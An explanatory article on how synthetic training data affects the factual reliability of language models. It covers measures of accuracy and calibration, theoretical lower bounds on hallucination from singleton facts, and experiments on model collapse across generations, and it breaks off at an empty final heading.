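# Synthetic training data and the factual reliability of future language models

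## What factual reliability and synthetic data mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text, including web pages, books, encyclopaedias and program code. Developers now add large amounts of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote wholly or in part. Language models already produce confabulations, plausible false statements that they present as fact (most papers call them hallucinations), and a model that learns from another model's writing may pick these up. But that writing may also be clearer and better checked than the average web page.

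### How a model learns from text

Training runs in stages. In the first and by far the largest, pre-training, the developer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text of T tokens, training pushes down the average loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The more probability it gave that token, the smaller the loss. Truth does not appear in the formula. A sentence with the wrong year for a battle counts exactly as much as a sentence with the right one.

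A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it by applying the same kind of training to a much smaller set of examples, typically a question or instruction followed by a good response. Reinforcement learning, or reward training, usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The score may be based on which of two answers people preferred or on an automatic test, such as running a piece of code. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for pre-training its Gemini 3 Pro models, and instruction, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data for later training.

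Training stages are not sharply separated. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model Soofi S on about 20 trillion tokens of broad text, then 6.6 trillion tokens of selected material with more code, reasoning and German, and finally 0.1 trillion tokens of long documents. The mixture included instruction-style examples from the first phase on. Synthetic text can enter in any of these phases.

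### Measures of reliability

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 factual questions. Model A answers every one and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B also gets 50 right, but gets only 10 wrong and replies "I don't know" to the other 40.

| Measure | What it counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers out of all questions | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | true claims out of the claims made | 50% | 83% |
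| Abstention | questions declined out of all questions | 0% | 40% |
| Calibration | match between confidence and frequency of being right | unknown without confidence levels | unknown without confidence levels |
| Honesty | match between what the model reports and what it has grounds to believe | not visible in the counts | not visible in the counts |

The models tie on accuracy, but a user who trusts Model A accepts five times as many false statements. Precision alone is also misleading because it leaves out the questions a model declines. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would have 100% precision but 1% accuracy.

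In longer answers, each claim is graded separately, and the line between answering and abstaining is less clear. *It's All Training* (2026), which measures precision on free-form descriptions of people, places and other entities, describes a useful middle course, giving the right century instead of a precise but wrong date. Evaluators must decide whether such a hedge earns full, partial or no credit, and that choice alone can lead two evaluations to score the same model differently.

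Measuring calibration also requires knowing how confident the model was. Confidence can be stated ("I am 90% sure") or implied by the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. Model A got half its answers right, so if it attached 90% confidence to each, it was overconfident by 40 percentage points. If it had attached 50% to each, it would have been perfectly calibrated without getting any more answers right.

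An honest model reports what it has grounds to believe, including its uncertainty and its failures, but it can still be wrong. Some of Model A's 50 errors may have been dishonest because it stated one answer flatly when its probabilities were spread thinly over a dozen. If every training document on the subject contained the same mistake, though, Model A may have been honest in repeating it. Model B is not automatically more honest, because "I don't know" is a misreport if the model's probabilities strongly favoured one answer. Honesty also covers what a model reports about its own work, such as whether it opened a source that it cites.

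### Synthetic data by origin of the information

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, define synthetic data as text from existing models or automated pipelines. This covers both an invented textbook and a corrected sum. To assess factual reliability, it helps to sort this text by where its information comes from, and especially by whether it includes any fresh data, meaning text that brings in information about the world from outside the chain of models.

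At one extreme, the generating model is the only source. Kang and colleagues made material of this kind by asking a model to write textbook chapters from outlines drawn from web pages. The model had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The outline fixes the topic, but the explanations, dates and examples come from what the model retained from its training. If a second model learns from these chapters and then writes text for a third, the result is a chain, and each round of training is one generation. Self-training, in which a model learns from a selection of its own outputs, also draws on what the model already contains, plus any information used to make the selection.

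Much of the synthetic text in current pre-training starts from a seed document, a human-written source that a model rewrites as cleaner prose, turns into questions and answers, or translates. The output is worded differently but should keep the seed's facts. *BeyondWeb* (2025) uses 20 billion training tokens in its standard experiment, half of them web text and half rephrasings of that text, and counts the knowledge from the internet as fixed at 10 billion tokens. For a fair comparison, the control model trains on the original 10 billion tokens twice.

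In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on outputs or probabilities from a stronger model (the teacher). This can give the student information that it lacked but that earlier models in the chain already contained.

The last possible origin is a check against the world by a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects generated text, such as a proof checker, a test, a source lookup or another model. Arithmetic is the simplest case. *It's All Training* describes the pipeline behind the SYNTH corpus, which changes the numbers in a template exercise and recomputes the solution, so the correct answer comes from the calculation and not from a model's memory. Data described as "filtered" has not necessarily been checked this way. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, lists formatting checks, schema validation, removal of duplicates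 and task-specific filtering for its synthetic questions, but a false answer can pass the first three.

Real datasets often combine origins. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline for twelve languages of India in which a model translates selected English documents in full, an automatic quality check filters the translations, and people review a sample. The English seed documents supply the facts and the check assesses the translation, so a false statement in the original could be translated faithfully into all twelve languages.

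Later sections follow this sorting, starting with unchecked model output, then covering rewritten documents and teacher models, and ending with ways to add a check.

### Why developers use synthetic data

The supply of high-quality human text is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of it, and notes that training sets are already approaching that size. Some website owners have also begun to block the crawlers that collect training text, according to *It's All Training*. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating or rewriting text. For the first phase of Soofi S, Droste and colleagues had a pool of about 16 trillion tokens, including synthetic text, and repeated the better parts to bring the total to 23 trillion.

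The shortage is worse for some languages, domains, tasks and formats. Droste and colleagues used translated and synthetic German because good native German text is far scarcer than English. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) similarly describes the company's specialised generator models as a way to add data in domains, languages, tasks or formats where it is scarce. Format may matter as much as topic. Web pages rarely set out a chain of reasoning, and they hardly ever record a program choosing a tool, using it and recovering from a mistake. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers make such records with several cooperating models, one proposing tasks, another carrying them out and a third criticising the results.

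In experiments with more than 1,000 models, Kang and colleagues found that, at larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural web text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, however, so it is only weak direct evidence of factual accuracy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that adding synthetic questions and answers in a 100-billion-token training run raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, and on the broader exam MMLU-Pro from 64.8 to 66.6. NVIDIA generated the new questions from the training portions of public question sets, so some of the gain may come from practice with the exam format.

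### How much of the training text is synthetic

Developers of open models publish the most detail about their training data. The models in *It's All Training* were trained only on SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. *Supernova* (2025) reports that its 100-billion-token corpus for a compact model is 46% filtered web pages, books and academic papers, 13% outputs of larger teacher models, 13% synthetic questions and answers, 5% synthetic extracts and 5% synthetic summaries. At least 36% of that corpus is therefore synthetic.

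The synthetic share is harder to determine for models trained on trillions of tokens. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. The mixture for their largest model contained 20 trillion tokens, and they trained the model on 17 trillion of these. If all the synthetic text went into that mixture, it made up roughly 40%, but the report does not state the share. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) likewise gives an amount, 2.1 trillion new tokens from rephrasing web pages of medium-high quality.

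Soofi S is unusually well documented, with a token count and a number of repetitions for every source, but its synthetic share is still hard to state as a single percentage. One family of largely synthetic science and reasoning text makes up 5.9% of the first phase, counting its five repetitions. Rephrased web pages, however, are counted in the "English Web" category, which makes up 50.3%. Calculating the total requires going through the sources one by one and deciding whether a repeated token counts once or five times.

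Most frontier laboratories, the developers of the most capable models, do not publish the synthetic share of their training data. Since August 2026 the European Union has enforced a rule requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. Providers must state whether they used synthetic data, of what type, and which models generated it, but the form has no field for the amount. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also gives a total above 10 trillion and adds that some of the synthetic data came from models the company has not released. Google names its own Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data, and none of the three companies gives a percentage.

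California requires even less. Under the state's law, whose text CounselStack reproduces, a developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data, but describing the purpose is optional. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers synthetic data in one short sentence.

Outside reviewers have criticized what companies disclose about their training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades the European forms, complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) of ambiguous answers about synthetic data. By December 2026 its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked one. AIAL gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency, Claude Opus 5 a C, and the small models trained on SYNTH an A+. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that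 companies were least transparent about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, but the two figures are hard to compare because the index added new indicators and companies.

### Two expectations

Some expect errors to compound when models train on text written by other models. A generator writes false statements as fluently as true ones, and pre-training gives the student model no signal to tell them apart. The student therefore inherits the generator's mistakes, adds some of its own, and may then generate training text for the next model. If each generation garbled 2% of the facts it inherited and nothing restored them, only about 82% would survive ten generations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this compounding in fields where answers are hard or impossible to verify, and connects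 it with model collapse, in which models lose rare content and then quality over several generations. Kang and colleagues note that even the developers of Phi-4, a Microsoft model in a series known for synthetic textbooks, acknowledged limited factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination as possible drawbacks of synthetic data.

The rival expectation is that synthetic data removes errors when it can be checked. Human text is full of mistakes that nobody will ever correct, but a developer can have a model write many candidate answers, test each one and train only on those that pass. If the test is sound, the remaining text is more accurate than the model that wrote it, and a model trained on that text can start the next round from a better position. A weaker form of the argument relies on sources instead of tests. *It's All Training* argues that when every training answer is traceable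 to a real encyclopaedia passage, training rewards verified facts over statements that only sound plausible. Both forms need something outside the generator to check against. Mathematics and programming provide this easily, and for harder fields the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research into whether separately trained verifier models could provide that check.

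## Why models state false facts, and which causes the training data can change

A model trained only on true sentences would still confabulate, even though people look for the source of errors in the training text, whether they expect synthetic data to spread errors or to remove them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that this confabulation occurs for one large class of facts, and the proof helps to separate the errors that better text can prevent from those it cannot.

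### Arbitrary and rule-governed facts

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. If the training text doesn't state a stranger's birthday, for example, the model has to guess it. By contrast, 572 < 120523 follows from a rule, so a model that has learned to compare numbers will get it right even if no document contains the inequality. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on rule-governed facts, however rare they are.

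Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts letters reliably. If the two models learned from similar text, R1 does better because of its method, not because it learned a fact that V3 lacks.

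### Estimating what the training text leaves out

A model's errors on arbitrary facts depend heavily on how much the training text omits. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It can be illustrated with a training set of n documents, each stating one fact and drawn independently from the same source. If the documents are shuffled and the last one is set aside, its fact is missing from the other n − 1 exactly when it is a singleton fact, one that appears only once in the training data. Every document is equally likely to be last, so the probability that the last document's fact is missing from the others equals the share of documents that state singleton facts. The next document from the source is in almost the same position, because it is compared with n documents instead of n − 1. The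 singleton share therefore estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next document states a fact that the training data lacks.

Suppose 100 million training documents each state one person's birthday. Some birthdays, such as Einstein's, appear in many documents, but 20 million documents contain the only mention of a person's birthday. The singleton share is then 20%, so about one in five new birthday statements from the same source will be about someone whose birthday is not in the training data.

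### The lower bound

A pre-trained model imitates its source, so about 20% of its birthday statements will pair a person with a date in a combination it has never read. It has no basis for preferring one date to another, and only one date in 365 is right, so nearly all of these statements will be false. These errors can occur even if the model has memorised every singleton perfectly, because they concern people whose birthdays the text never gave.

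Kalai and Vempala turn this into a formula. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C ≥ S − M − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

C is the confabulation rate, the share of the model's unprompted statements that are false. S is the singleton share, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents n. M is the model's miscalibration. The last two terms are safety margins. In the first, e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones, so the margin is tiny for facts such as paper citations, where invented examples vastly outnumber real ones. The second shrinks as the training set grows and is below 7/√n for 99% certainty.

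Calibration here concerns how often statements occur. Group together the statements that the model would write with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, on average, the statements in each group occur in the source with that probability. M measures how much probability one would have to move to make this true. Poor calibration can lower the floor because accurate probabilities don't guarantee true sentences. A model that correctly gives each possible date a probability of 1/365 can still write a false sentence, because generating text means picking one date and stating it without qualification.

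A calibrated model can also get close to this floor. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that memorises the training facts, spreads the remaining probability evenly over everything else, and confabulates at a rate no higher than the singleton share. The procedure would be useless as a language model, but it shows that the floor can't be much higher.

The formula gives different predictions for different types of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Books and articles usually appear in several catalogues and reference lists, so the bound does not imply that a calibrated model must invent them. Models have often invented them anyway. Kalai and Vempala suggest this may be because models have limited capacity and must fit many other kinds of information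 into their parameters besides titles.

The proof assumes independent documents with at most one fact each, no falsehoods in the text, and no clue to which unseen statements are true. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier, but Kalai and Vempala concede that the floor might be lower for real text, where a document can contain many overlapping facts.

### Judging a statement and writing one

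Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general result by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half the examples are true statements from the source and half are falsehoods picked at random. Judging is easier, in the sense that any model that writes well can also be used as a judge. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise.

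Suppose this judge wrongly accepts a fraction a of the falsehoods. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a fraction a of what it writes. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects a fraction r of the true text. If the model is calibrated at the threshold, about a fraction r of its own writing also falls below the threshold. True statements can fill very little of that space, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest is false. The model's error rate is therefore at least about a + r, while the judge's error rate on the half-and-half test is (a + r)/2. With V for the number of valid responses and d for miscalibration at the threshold, the result is

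error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − d

Anything that makes true statements hard to tell from false ones therefore also causes errors in what a model writes. If the training text omits an arbitrary fact, no method can judge statements about it better than chance. Models rarely misspell words, because correct spelling is easy to recognize.

The 2025 paper also covers questions and "I don't know" answers, and it gives a more useful guarantee for birthdays. In the 2024 formula, with 364 wrong dates for every right one and 99% certainty, the first safety margin alone is about 0.82. That exceeds a singleton share of 0.20, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. Under the newer formula, a calibrated model's error rate on the 100 million birthdays is at least about 18%. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, close to that minimum.

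Pre-training tends to make d small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down a little would reduce its loss, and training works by reducing loss. Later training can undo this. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They also stress that only pre-trained models have to confabulate. A program that used a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else, would never confabulate.

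The theory's proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues list false training text as a separate cause of false output, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". They expect it to push the error rate above the floor, since models are known to repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories from their training data.

### Innovation

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid confabulating by giving up calibration. They defined a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes a statement absent from its training data. If the training data contains no errors, a model that never innovates cannot confabulate. They proved that, under most of the same assumptions, a model that innovates at all will almost certainly confabulate, and that nearly all of its innovations are likely to be false. Poor calibration therefore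 helps only to the extent that it stops the model from making new statements. More training data does not help if the innovation rate stays the same.

In a modest test of this, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share that failed closely tracked the share of new text, but the question tests whether a text makes sense more than whether it is true.

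The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true, which is wrong for much of science. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) add a category between arbitrary and rule-governed facts for candidates that the data makes plausible but does not settle. They trained two open-weight models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. With a higher share, the models recovered more real materials that entered the database after the training snapshot. The models also made more false proposals in a test on unseen materials from the original snapshot. A developer who suppresses everything new would lose such discoveries along with the confabulations.

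### Changing the singleton share by experiment

Miao and Kearns (2025; final version February 2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first tested bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. The facts were film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They gave each record a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, so that a few records had very many copies and most had few, then drew 10,000 training examples from these copies. By adjusting the shape of the distribution, they raised the singleton share from 0% to 100%. Confabulation rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton share, as the formula allows, because miscalibration rose too.

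Miao and Kearns then held the singleton share fixed and gave extra weight to some of the examples. In some cases, giving extra weight to about 6% of them halved the confabulation rate. The models became overconfident about the facts in those examples, so they wrote them more often and wrote fewer statements of the kind where rare truths and plausible falsehoods are hard to tell apart. In the formula, the extra weight raises M and leaves S unchanged. The benefit disappeared when Miao and Kearns extended the extra weight to the whole training set, because doubling every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

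For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies with seven attributes each. At a singleton share of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut confabulation in the model T5-Small by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed at its earlier level, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased confabulation, and repetition at the start cut it by only 8% to 10%. Most current language models share GPT-2's basic design, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what they would gain.

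The 40% also refers to free writing, where the subject is left to the model. A model that tends to write about familiar people will make fewer false statements in such biographies, but it can't avoid an obscure person when a user asks about one. Miao and Kearns warn that, as a related side effect, the model may keep bringing up the repeated facts where nobody wants them.

Evidence from larger models suggests that they invent fewer facts about things that appear often in training text, but only in some domains. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote particular academic papers and used citation counts to estimate how often each paper appears in training text. Confabulation fell as citations rose, across models and disciplines. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical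 concept is in hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it. This may be because hospital notes are a poor guide to training text, where even a common diagnosis may seldom appear beside its code.

### Why paraphrasing does not remove the bound

If singletons set the minimum confabulation rate, a developer might hope to remove that minimum by having a model restate every fact once in different words. The theory ignores wording, so two paraphrases count as two appearances of one fact. In the birthday example, the training set would grow to 200 million documents with no singletons, and the formula's lower bound on the confabulation rate would seem to fall to zero.

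But the singleton share is only an estimate of the missing mass, and paraphrasing makes that estimate wrong. Turing's method is to set one document aside and check whether its fact is new to the rest. This works if the documents are independent. If every document has a paraphrase, the paraphrase is always among the rest, so no fact ever looks new. Yet the birthdays that were missing from the data are still missing, and they still account for about one in five new birthday statements. Kalai and Vempala's central theorem refers to the missing mass itself and uses the singleton share only in the last step, to estimate it. Their floor for a calibrated model therefore stays at about 20%. In the bigram models, repeating every example likewise removed all the singletons but didn't change the confabulation rate.

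Paraphrasing cannot give a model a fact it has never read, such as a person's birthday, but it can still make the model more reliable in two ways. First, a real model often fails to retain a fact it has read only once. Several wordings may help it do so, as later experiments on rewritten documents show, and this reduces errors above the floor. Second, repetition can disturb calibration. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained a model for three or five passes over the same data, its calibration error increased with the singleton share, and extra singletons no longer led to more discoveries.

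### What synthetic data can change

Repetition is the easiest thing for a developer to adjust, because a generator can restate chosen facts as often as needed. Restating facts that were in the training data but that the model did not learn should improve accuracy. Restating only a few facts makes the model more cautious about what it writes, but also biases it somewhat towards those facts. Repeating randomly chosen examples wastes some effort on facts the model has already learned, so Miao and Kearns suggest repeating facts that appear only once in the training data, though they have not tested this.

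Rewriting a seed document may remove errors or add new ones, depending on how careful the rewrite is. The bound does not protect against false statements in the training text, because its definition of a fact is purely statistical. Das and Srivastava explain that any statement the source could produce counts as a fact. If the source is another model, its confabulations count too, and a student could repeat them all and still have a confabulation rate of zero by the theory's measure.

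New training text lowers the missing mass by covering more facts. In the birthday example, the floor falls only if the new text gives birthdays that the old text lacked. A model could write such text from a civil register, or a teacher model that had learned the dates could pass them on to a student model. Collecting more documents of the same kind may help less than expected. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural distributions a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Facts that follow a rule have no such floor, because a program can generate as many correct examples, such as sums, as the model needs to learn the rule.

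*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding examples of abstention to the pre-training text would not resolve most confabulations, even if every false statement were also removed. A calibrated model reproduces the rate of abstention in its training text. If half of the documents about obscure people give the birthday as unknown, the model will do the same about half the time and invent a date the other half. Those abstentions reflect what the writers did not know, which differs from what the model gets wrong. Developers have to train the model before they can identify its errors and, in later training, teach it to decline those questions, though most of the tests they use to judge the result still reward guessing.

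## Training repeatedly on unchecked model output

The simplest way to train on synthetic data is to reuse a model's output without checking it against anything outside the model. The next model trains on that text, then generates the training text for the model after it. Most warnings about synthetic data come from experiments that repeat this loop for several generations.

### How the loop loses a fact

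Suppose a training set has a million documents that each state one fact, and a perfect model learns exactly how often each fact occurs. The model then writes a million documents, which become the next training set. A fact stated in only one of the original documents has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each new document. On average it will appear once, but the probability that it appears nowhere is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. No later model can learn a fact that has disappeared, and the facts that remain can disappear in the same way in the next round. After ten generations, about 84% of the facts that started with one document have disappeared, compared with about 18% of those that started with ten and practically none of those that started with a hundred.

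In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The first model trained on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later model trained on 30,000 tokens written by the one before. After twelve generations, four in five of the rarer words had disappeared from the training text. A random-draw model based on word counts, without any fitting to the results, predicted the surviving share to within three percentage points at every generation. When each training set contained 10% newly drawn human text, 49% of the rarer words survived, and with 30% human text, 75% did.

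The perfect model in the lottery never writes a false sentence and loses facts only because each training set is a finite sample. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this statistical approximation error and regard it as the main source of model collapse. They also describe functional expressivity error, which occurs when a model cannot represent the pattern in its data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks, for example, gives a high probability to values between the peaks, which hardly ever occur. A third type, functional approximation error, comes from the training procedure, which may settle on a poor fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Both of these errors can lead a model to produce statements that the original source never would.

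Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. When sampling error is the only source of error, a lost item can never return, so a loop that runs long enough is certain to end in late collapse, with the model repeating a single item.

### The experiment behind the warnings

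In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it generate another, and repeated this for nine generations. They ran the whole process five times with different random seeds.

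The results are given in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also received a random 10% of the original data and trained for ten passes instead of five, and performance fell only slightly.

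The samples look worse than one would expect from these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The loop destroyed the connection to the subject. The first model's continuation was already unreliable, however, because it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The loop did not cause that confabulation, since the first model had trained only on human text.

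Later generations produced more of the sentences that were likely under the first model, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Part of the narrowing may come from beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used to generate the text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to leave out rare ones. They also tested whether repeated phrases were to blame by penalising repetition, but perplexity doubled.

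### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the version with no original data, each synthetic dataset replaced the one before, whereas old pages on the internet mostly stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories, and each trained model wrote a new dataset of the same size. Loss on the original stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but at every model size it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

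Accumulating data also gives later models more text to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which each new synthetic dataset was larger than the last but replaced it. The loss still rose, but more slowly. Keeping the earlier data therefore mattered more than training on more text.

They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the newest batch at generation i is only 1/i of the pool. It can shift the fitted rule by about 1/i, which adds about 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65, so the error stays below 1.65 times the first model's.

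Image models were a partial exception, because their error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses. Results on TinyStories are also weak evidence about factual reliability, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories and the stories contain hardly any facts.

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. In one, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, starting with data from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset for training models to follow instructions. Each model then generated about 12,500 new examples. In all three settings, models collapsed when new data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data.

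They also tried a compromise in which all the data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. A developer might need to do this because its computing budget may not grow as fast as the supply of synthetic text. Loss rose more than with full accumulation and less than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. Rare facts can still disappear while the average loss is stable. By the tenth model, the pool holds one original batch and nine synthetic ones. A fact that appears once in the original batch, and that no model has repeated, has a 10% chance of being in that model's sample. But it stays in the pool, so a later model may learn it.

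Accumulating data is not guaranteed to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, studies maximum likelihood, the principle behind the loss formula used in pre-training. It proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that each generation has enough samples. It also gives artificial examples where those assumptions fail and models collapse arbitrarily fast even though the data accumulate.

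### Strong model collapse

Even if error stops growing, it may settle at a higher level than real data alone would have allowed. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed linear regression on a mixture of real data and synthetic data that follows a slightly wrong rule. With plenty of data, the error is about

error ≈ v·d/n + p²c²

where n is the number of examples, d the number of parameters, v the amount of random noise, p the synthetic share, and c² the distance between the wrong rule and the right one. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Dohmatob and colleagues call the resulting plateau strong model collapse. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the plateau but does not remove it unless their weight falls to almost nothing.

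They warn that as little as 1% synthetic data can have this effect, and a later survey, *Context Collapse* (2026), puts the figure at 0.1%. Both figures are defensible because the formula has no safe threshold, but the plateau depends on the square of the synthetic share. If v and c² are both 1, a 1% share puts the plateau at 0.0001, and the first term shrinks to that level only at 10,000 examples per parameter. With a 50% share, the plateau is 0.25, which the first term reaches at four examples per parameter.

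Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data, and they expected performance to plateau eventually. When trained only on synthetic stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

These findings are compatible with those on accumulation, which concern whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps reducing it. The kind of error also differs. In the regression proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, each generation adds random noise, which partly averages out as the pool grows. The wrong rule in *Strong Model Collapse* causes error in the same direction every time. A false date that many web pages have copied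 from a chatbot is more like the wrong rule, because training on more such pages will not correct it.

### The dispute over definitions and realism

Researchers disagree about whether these results amount to collapse partly because they define the word differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under some, any increase in loss is collapse, while others require loss to grow without limit. Others concern the disappearance of rare data or the appearance of text that the original source would never have produced. In an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which is collapse only if a limited increase counts. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition.

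Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming experiments are unrealistic, because developers train on more and better data each time and keep the old data. In *Comments on Shumailov et al*, Schaeffer objects that even the run with 10% original data replaced the other 90% and kept the dataset the same size. He also points out that this small amount of real data improved the results.

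Their other objection is that total collapse would take a very long time. In the sampling lottery, the number of generations before only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For a dataset as large as the public web, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun. But rare facts would disappear much sooner, because the lottery removes about 37% of singleton facts in the first generation, whether the training set has a million documents or a trillion.

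Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the accumulation papers, so they are not neutral in this dispute. They are more cautious in their forecast than in their criticism. They do not expect loss to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they do expect models to lose some rare content, and they say nobody knows how much or how fast.

### Testing facts instead of text

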